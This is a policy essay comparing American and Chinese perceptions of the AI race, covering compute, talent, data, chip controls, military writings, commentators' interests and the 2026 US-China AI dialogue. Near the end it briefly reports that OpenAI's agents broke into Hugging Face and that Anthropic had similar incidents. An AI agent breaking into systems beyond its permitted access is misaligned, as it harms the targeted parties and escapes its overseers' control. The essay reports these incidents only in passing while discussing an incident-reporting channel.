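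Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* points out that China has roughly 105 million manufacturing workers and the United States 13 million. It also cites an MIT finding that 95% of AI deployments in America had no measurable effect on profit or loss. That figure is hard to use in a comparison without an equivalent one for China. Graylin reports that China accounts for 54% of the world's industrial robot installations, and that ByteDance's chatbot Doubao has more than 100 million daily users. A country can lead in robots and chatbots but lag in business software, so Rudd and the Foreign Affairs article may both be partly right.

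A third group measures how far Chinese models have spread abroad. Every week since February, Chinese models have handled more than 30% of the text that American companies send through OpenRouter, with a peak of 46%, according to CNBC figures quoted by ASPI. These companies are a small and price-conscious part of the market, since many large firms buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. When an American firm improves its business with a cheap Chinese model, it also isn't obvious whether that counts as AI diffusion for the United States or for China.

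Graylin and Rudd both think China is ahead in applying AI, but they may not have reached that view independently, because Rudd runs the Asia Society and Graylin has a post there.

Rudd has also disagreed with another experienced observer about why Chinese AI does well. The Straits Times' *What the West misses when it judges China's dogged AI pursuit* describes a September conversation in which he stressed state subsidies. Vivian Balakrishnan, Singapore's foreign minister, thought that fierce competition between Chinese companies mattered too, and Rudd accepted that both were at work. Balakrishnan said Beijing was determined not to miss another industrial revolution, but acknowledged that he was "projecting into China's motivations".

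### Six beliefs about China's advantages

Qian published her analysis in December 2026, after a trip to Washington where several people told her that the United States should get further ahead before slowing down. She asked how far ahead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. She thinks six beliefs keep that question unanswered. Three concern China's AI inputs, which are talent, electricity and data. The others concern commercial success, the use of freely available models, and diffusion. In her view, people wrongly treat "ambitions as achievements, resources as useful capabilities, and examples as the whole landscape".

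She notes that some famous researchers, such as Moonshot's chief executive, have gone back to China, but she cites a study of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 of whom were still at American institutions in 2025. Chinese companies pay about an eighth of what American ones offer, and their researchers have fewer chips to experiment with. This is good evidence against a mass return, but the study followed only people who had already left China. 80,000 Hours says that more and more of the country's top researchers never leave, so China's pool of talent could grow quickly even if no one came back.

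Qian accepts that China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but says that it generates less per person and that industry uses almost two-thirds of the total. The per-person figure seems irrelevant, because it doesn't show how much spare power is available for data centres. According to Dan Wang, China has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2020, against about 200 in the United States. Qian's stronger argument is that Chinese companies lack chips, which electricity can't replace.

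The belief that China has an advantage in data rests on its surveillance and its huge internet companies. Qian points out that Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of the text on the web, and that platforms such as WeChat keep outside companies from collecting their text. The first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text, also matters less than it used to. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that this stage will have fallen from 67% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing in early 2024 to 7% by late 2026, while later stages of training will have risen from 5% to 55%. These later stages need specialised data, which Chinese companies still buy.

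She concludes that none of these three advantages would matter much during a slowdown. Whether she is right depends on how long it lasts. Let G be the American lead in months, u the American pace during the slowdown as a share of the normal pace, and a the Chinese pace on the same scale. If a is greater than u, China draws level after

t = G ÷ (a − u) months

If America stops and China continues at the normal American pace, a 6.5-month lead lasts 6.5 months. If America slows to half speed instead, the lead lasts 13 months. On Graylin's estimate of the lead, say 2.5 months, it would last only five months at half speed.

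The calculation also depends on whether China could keep up its pace alone. The Washington Examiner's *America's AI edge is trust. China is betting we'll squander it* quotes a White House memorandum of April 2026 that describes "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns", mainly from China, to distil American models, which means training other models on their answers. 80,000 Hours argues that China could not keep up without American help. If American companies slowed to half speed and Chinese companies, with less to copy, slowed equally, China would never catch up. Graylin doubts that copying explains much of China's progress, because Chinese researchers publish more than 40% of the world's AI papers and nearly all AI companies distil one another's models. He may be right that copying doesn't explain most of it, but even a modest contribution would mean that China took longer to catch up if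 American companies slowed down.

Qian calls the problem more psychological than technical. She argues that people who fear losing a race pick out evidence of Chinese strength and overreact to it. That fits what Jervis wrote about rivals, but it can't explain every worry about China. An official could accept all her figures and still think six months is too small a margin for error.

### Interest and error

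AI companies have often used China to argue for what they already wanted. Mark Zuckerberg jogged around Tiananmen Square in 2016, when he was courting the Chinese government. Two years later he told the Senate that restricting American work on facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the Trump administration's AI plan and used it to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data.

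American AI companies with different products draw different conclusions from the rivalry with China. Anthropic, whose models compete with Chinese ones, wants stricter controls on chips. Nvidia, which sells chips, has argued that America wins by selling them to China. If their errors came mainly from ignorance of China, we might expect the two companies to recommend similar policies. Their disagreement suggests that commercial interest affects the policies they recommend, though both could sincerely believe that China is a serious competitor.

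People can also acquire a financial stake because of what they believe. Aschenbrenner started an investment fund shortly after publishing *Situational Awareness*, and it now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion, much of it in energy, chip and data-centre companies. This suggests that he meant what he wrote, since he and his investors would lose money if he were badly wrong, but it also gives him a reason to keep others worried. Amodei's incentives are mixed too, because stricter chip controls would hurt Anthropic's Chinese competitors, while slower development of frontier AI would reduce Anthropic's own sales.

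The critics have interests too. Graylin spent 35 years helping American multinationals build technology businesses in China, and he argues for narrower export controls. Ó hÉigeartaigh works on AI governance, and the agreements with China that he recommends would need people like him. 80,000 Hours wants to slow AI down, and its argument is stronger if China depends on American chips. Transformer discloses that its main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, once gave $30 million to OpenAI, has close links with Anthropic and supported organisations that helped shape the chip controls. Transformer's article criticises several of them, so the funding probably didn't dictate its conclusions.

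Some critics exaggerate as badly as the executives do. Common Dreams' *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative*, from October 2026, says the evidence seems to show that the China threat is "nothing more than a performative manipulation". That can't be entirely right, because Chinese models did come within months of the American frontier, and Dan Wang and Kahl, who have no AI model to sell, take the competition seriously.

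*The China Debate We're Not Having* (Kuo, 2026) records Samm Sacks, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, saying at an April conference that "rivalry serves specific actors and specific interests". The warning is fair, but a list of public statements can't show how often speakers' interests override their judgement. An executive who thought China was far behind would have had little reason to tell Congress so, and nobody would have quoted him if he had.

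## What Chinese specialists and officials believe about American AI

Leading Chinese researchers have told audiences at home that China may not overtake America in AI soon, although American executives often warn that it is catching up. At an AI conference at Tsinghua University in Beijing in January 2026, researchers from Alibaba, the internet company Tencent and several start-ups gave less than a 20% chance that any Chinese company would overtake OpenAI or Google DeepMind within three to five years. One speaker thought even that might be "highly optimistic", according to eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026).

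### What Chinese AI companies say about the gap

Their main reason was computing power. Lin Junyang, technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, said American AI companies had 10 to 100 times as much of it, and that serving customers already took up most of what Chinese companies had. If so, the gap in computing power for research is wider than the overall gap. An American company with ten times the computing power of a Chinese one would have 25 times as much for research if it spent half of its total on research and the Chinese company had only a fifth left over.

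Outsiders' estimates of the ratio between the two countries range from 7:1 to 16:1, so Lin's upper figure looks high. But he was comparing companies, and China may divide its chips among more of them. An unnamed Chinese AI expert said at a meeting in Tokyo that hundreds of small and medium-sized Chinese companies were competing with one another (Kulacki, 2025, *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI*).

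Tang Jie, chief scientist of Zhipu, thought the American lead might be widening, because American companies had many models they had not released. These companies do hold back strong models, as Anthropic did with Mythos later that year. But nobody outside the companies could compare the unreleased models, so their existence doesn't show that the lead was growing. An American who fears China can make the same argument about unreleased Chinese models, and both claims are hard to refute.

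Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist and a former OpenAI researcher, was more hopeful. He said the world's leading AI company in three to five years could be Chinese, and pointed to how quickly Chinese firms had come to lead in electric vehicles. Lin, Tang and Yao all work on large models in China, so differences in technical expertise probably don't explain their disagreement. Anyone scoring their forecasts around 2030 will first have to decide what counts as overtaking. Rankings can change from week to week, as Kimi K3's brief spell in third place shows.

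The pessimists had some reason to stress their difficulties. A company short of chips may want help from the state, and Tang hoped researchers would get some relief from constant product launches. Chinese companies try to look strong to other audiences. Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs* describes a visit by foreign specialists whose hosts tried hard to impress them. The Beijing News then quoted an unnamed source who claimed more practical experience than the visitors had, "apart from top American AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic". That exception is rather convincing because the source was boasting and had no need to make it.

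Huang Ping, who studies innovation at the Chinese University of Hong Kong in Shenzhen, complained in September 2025 that some Chinese experts had developed a "blind" confidence in their country's technology. Sinification's *China's AI Path and the Needham Question* translates his essay. His team had done two years of fieldwork in research institutes and companies, where people rated China's technical level much lower than public opinion did. He called the AI contest a stalemate, with America ahead in general models and chips and China strong in industrial uses. The people closest to the work seem to have judged more soberly, but they were mostly judging China's technology, which they could see for themselves.

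### What Chinese military writers say

The best-known study of Chinese military opinion on AI, *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024), is now quite old. Bresnick read 130 articles on AI and war that Chinese journals published from 2020 to 2022, and analysed 59 that discussed obstacles to China's use of military AI. Members of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) or its academies wrote 20 of these, people in the defence industry 16, and civilian academics 12. Most of the rest gave no affiliation.

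Most of the writers thought the United States was ahead. One group at Tsinghua wrote that Chinese military AI was "still in its infancy", which Bresnick thinks may be an overstatement. Others complained that some units still kept data on paper, and that China had little combat data for training AI because it had not fought a war in more than four decades.

Bresnick chose the 59 articles because they discussed obstacles, so they were more likely than the other 71 to describe China as behind. If "most" means just over half of the 59, that is about 30 of the 130 articles, or 23%. He also treated recommendations as signs of weakness, reasoning that openly criticising the PLA can damage a career. This is sensible, but someone who recommends better sensors may think the current ones are already good.

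The same danger to careers makes open admissions of Chinese weakness more believable, unless the writer had something to gain. For example, the vice chairman of a sensor industry association wrote that Chinese sensors were well below the best foreign models, and that the state should fund companies developing better ones. OpenAI has similarly cited competition from China when asking the US government for favourable rules.

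Almost all these articles came out before ChatGPT and before the American chip controls of October 2022. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than 100 journal articles and press pieces from January 2024 to July 2025, though it used only the abstracts of some. PLA writers still worried about a shortage of data. They also worried about officers who did not understand AI, and about "information cocoons", in which commanders overlook whatever the system does not show them.

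Most of Bresnick's writers feared that AI could make wars start or escalate more easily, and some feared losing control of it, but Wang and colleagues found little discussion of either danger. The difference may reflect the studies' sources rather than a decline in the PLA's concern. Wang and colleagues drew heavily on engineering journals such as *Tactical Missile Technology*, while Bresnick's articles included essays on ethics and on nuclear stability. An engineer writing about drone navigation has little reason to discuss nuclear escalation. Wang and colleagues add that PLA writers may lack interest in such topics, keep them for classified journals, or leave them to civilians.

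Silence in public journals is therefore weak evidence of what military planners think, just as the absence of AGI from China's AI Plus plan is weak evidence that China has no secret AGI programme.

The Chinese armed forces are trying to buy AI, whatever their doubts. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined thousands of PLA requests to suppliers from 2023 and 2024 to learn about its plans for AI in command, intelligence and targeting. Americans who read only these requests will see a confident rival rather than the anxious one that appears in the journals. Both impressions could fit the same army, because an army that thinks it is behind has a good reason to place more orders.

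### How Chinese specialists read American aims

Huang has a modest view of Chinese technology and is deeply suspicious of American intentions. He wrote that the American elite agreed that winning in AI meant seizing global leadership. He read the White House's AI plan of July 2025 as a bid for indisputable dominance that would turn AI into a new "colonial" tool. He added that Washington's real fear was that China would use AI to rebuild the world economic order, which he said China did not intend to do.

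President Trump has given Chinese readers some grounds for this. At a summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, he called the United States "the world leader in superintelligence" and rejected "any form of globalist regulation", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). But Huang sees more unity in America than there is, since Anthropic and Nvidia want opposite policies on chips. He also assumes China is harmless. Jervis described both errors in 1968. Americans also see too much unity in their rival when they treat every Chinese AI plan as a move in a race to AGI.

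Chinese specialists give conflicting accounts of whether American export controls work. After talking to Chinese experts in Tokyo, Kulacki concluded that restrictions were once again leading to Chinese progress, though he admits that nobody can know how Chinese technology would have developed without them. Lin's complaint about computing power suggests that the controls hurt. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes an industry working around a shortage. Both accounts could be right, because a lack of chips can slow a company this year and also push its suppliers to make better chips. The audience also matters, because telling Americans that their controls have failed is one way of asking them to lift the controls, whereas Lin was speaking to other Chinese researchers.

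A Chinese official who shares Huang's view of American aims could also reasonably suspect that talks on AI safety were a way to probe Chinese capabilities. What a country tests for, and how, reveals something about what its models can do. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said in November that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

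Bessent gave that official another reason for suspicion ten days later, when he said American companies had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. American officials could have the same suspicion about China, and neither side can easily prove its good faith without revealing information it wants to protect.

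### Whether Chinese experts fear AI

Some Chinese scientists are worried about AI itself. The WIRED article *I Met With China's Top AI Experts. They're Freaking Out, Too* reports from a conference in Beijing's Zhongguancun district with sessions on recursive self-improvement, in which models would keep improving their own code. Conversations there are poor evidence of how common the alarm is, because people who fear self-improving AI are more likely to attend.

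Official standards are better evidence that the concern has spread beyond a few scientists. The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, an interview with Brian Tse of Concordia AI, describes Chinese national standards that explicitly cover catastrophic risks, including loss of control. Tse's organisation works on AI safety, so he has an interest in showing that China takes it seriously, but anyone can check what a published standard covers. Chinese officials may mean more by "safety" than Americans do. The expert in Tokyo said his government was very concerned about AI's disruptive social, cultural and political effects.

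These worries contrast with public optimism about AI in China. The New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* reports that in a KPMG survey of 47 countries, 69% of people in China said AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35% of Americans.

Chinese experts' public statements are hard to interpret because the state limits what advice they may give, as an article in Lawfare explains. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* says that prudent people keep quiet about beliefs that conflict with Party guidelines, and that prominent people may repeat a message because they were told to. Outsiders therefore learn most from a scientist's warning when the leadership has not yet taken a position. Now that Xi Jinping says AI must remain under human control, they learn less from a scientist who agrees with him.

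Censorship also affects what Chinese readers learn about Americans. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* describes a nearly complete Chinese translation of Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that left out the paragraph naming the Communist Party as a threat. A Chinese version of "AI 2027", an American forecast of rapid AI progress, dropped everything about China. People who read only these versions will understand the argument that AI is dangerous, but may overestimate how willing the Americans who make it are to work with Beijing. Specialists who read English can read the originals instead.

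In Washington, the pressure on experts comes more from colleagues than from the state. Someone quoted in The Wire China warned that when everybody uses confrontational language, people may seem to hold more confrontational views than they do. Chinese analysts who read American experts therefore have some trouble telling what those experts really think, though less than Americans have with Chinese experts.

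### The two sides compared

| Question | Common American claim | Common Chinese claim | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the best models? | China has caught up or soon will | America leads, perhaps by more than public scores suggest | An American lead of some months |
| Who has more computing power? | America, by far | America, by far | Both are right |
| Who leads in military AI? | China could overtake America | America is ahead | Little public evidence |
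| What does the rival want? | Beijing is racing to AGI | Washington wants dominance | A secret Chinese AGI programme looks unlikely; American leaders want to stay ahead but disagree about how |
| Do chip controls work? | They protect the American lead | They hurt, or they spur China on | Probably some of each |

The two sides come closest to agreeing on things engineers can count or test. They disagree most about intentions, and each thinks the other is more united and more aggressive than the evidence justifies. Chinese engineers have judged the gap between American and Chinese models more accurately than the Americans who announced that it had closed, although the engineers may overestimate what American companies are hiding.

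The claims about military AI don't contradict each other, since the Americans are mostly talking about the future and the Chinese about the present, but they can still contribute to a security dilemma. Shi Haiming and two colleagues at China's National University of Defense Technology warned in 2024 that autonomous weapons would make it easier for a "hegemonic country" to intervene abroad, and might start an arms race. American planners can draw similar conclusions from the PLA's orders. Neither military publishes the test results that would show which is ahead, and both have budgets to justify.

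Mistaken estimates of a rival can also affect policy at home. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, argue that since 2017 Beijing has adjusted the balance between controlling and promoting AI as its view of China's relative strength has changed. If they are right, a Chinese leadership that overestimated America's lead could regulate its own companies differently as a result.

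### What the dialogue has produced

The two governments held their first AI dialogue in September 2026 as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the dialogue. On 26 September, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced that the countries would hold another round in November and set up a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House also said the leaders had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Xinhua's report used only the term "artificial intelligence".

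Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement. According to Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. That is a more general aim than the military agreement Bessent described. Even Bessent's account does not specify whether a person must approve each target or only give the first order, or how either country could check that the other was complying.

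The two sides have made slow progress on the incident channel. They agreed in September to establish it, but two months later The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* described an agreement in principle to explore such a mechanism, with its scope and operation still unclear. A working channel could stop one country from mistaking the other's runaway AI agents for a deliberate attack. But a government can report only the incidents it knows about, and companies may not discover them right away. OpenAI took nine days to discover that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic took about three months to find the first of its incidents.

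Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington announced new limits on Chinese companies' use of American chips in overseas data centres, and Beijing threatened countermeasures. The next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, but there seems to be no public account of its results. Sun Chenghao, a security specialist at Tsinghua, told The Straits Times that a key test would be whether the leaders' agreements became working arrangements.
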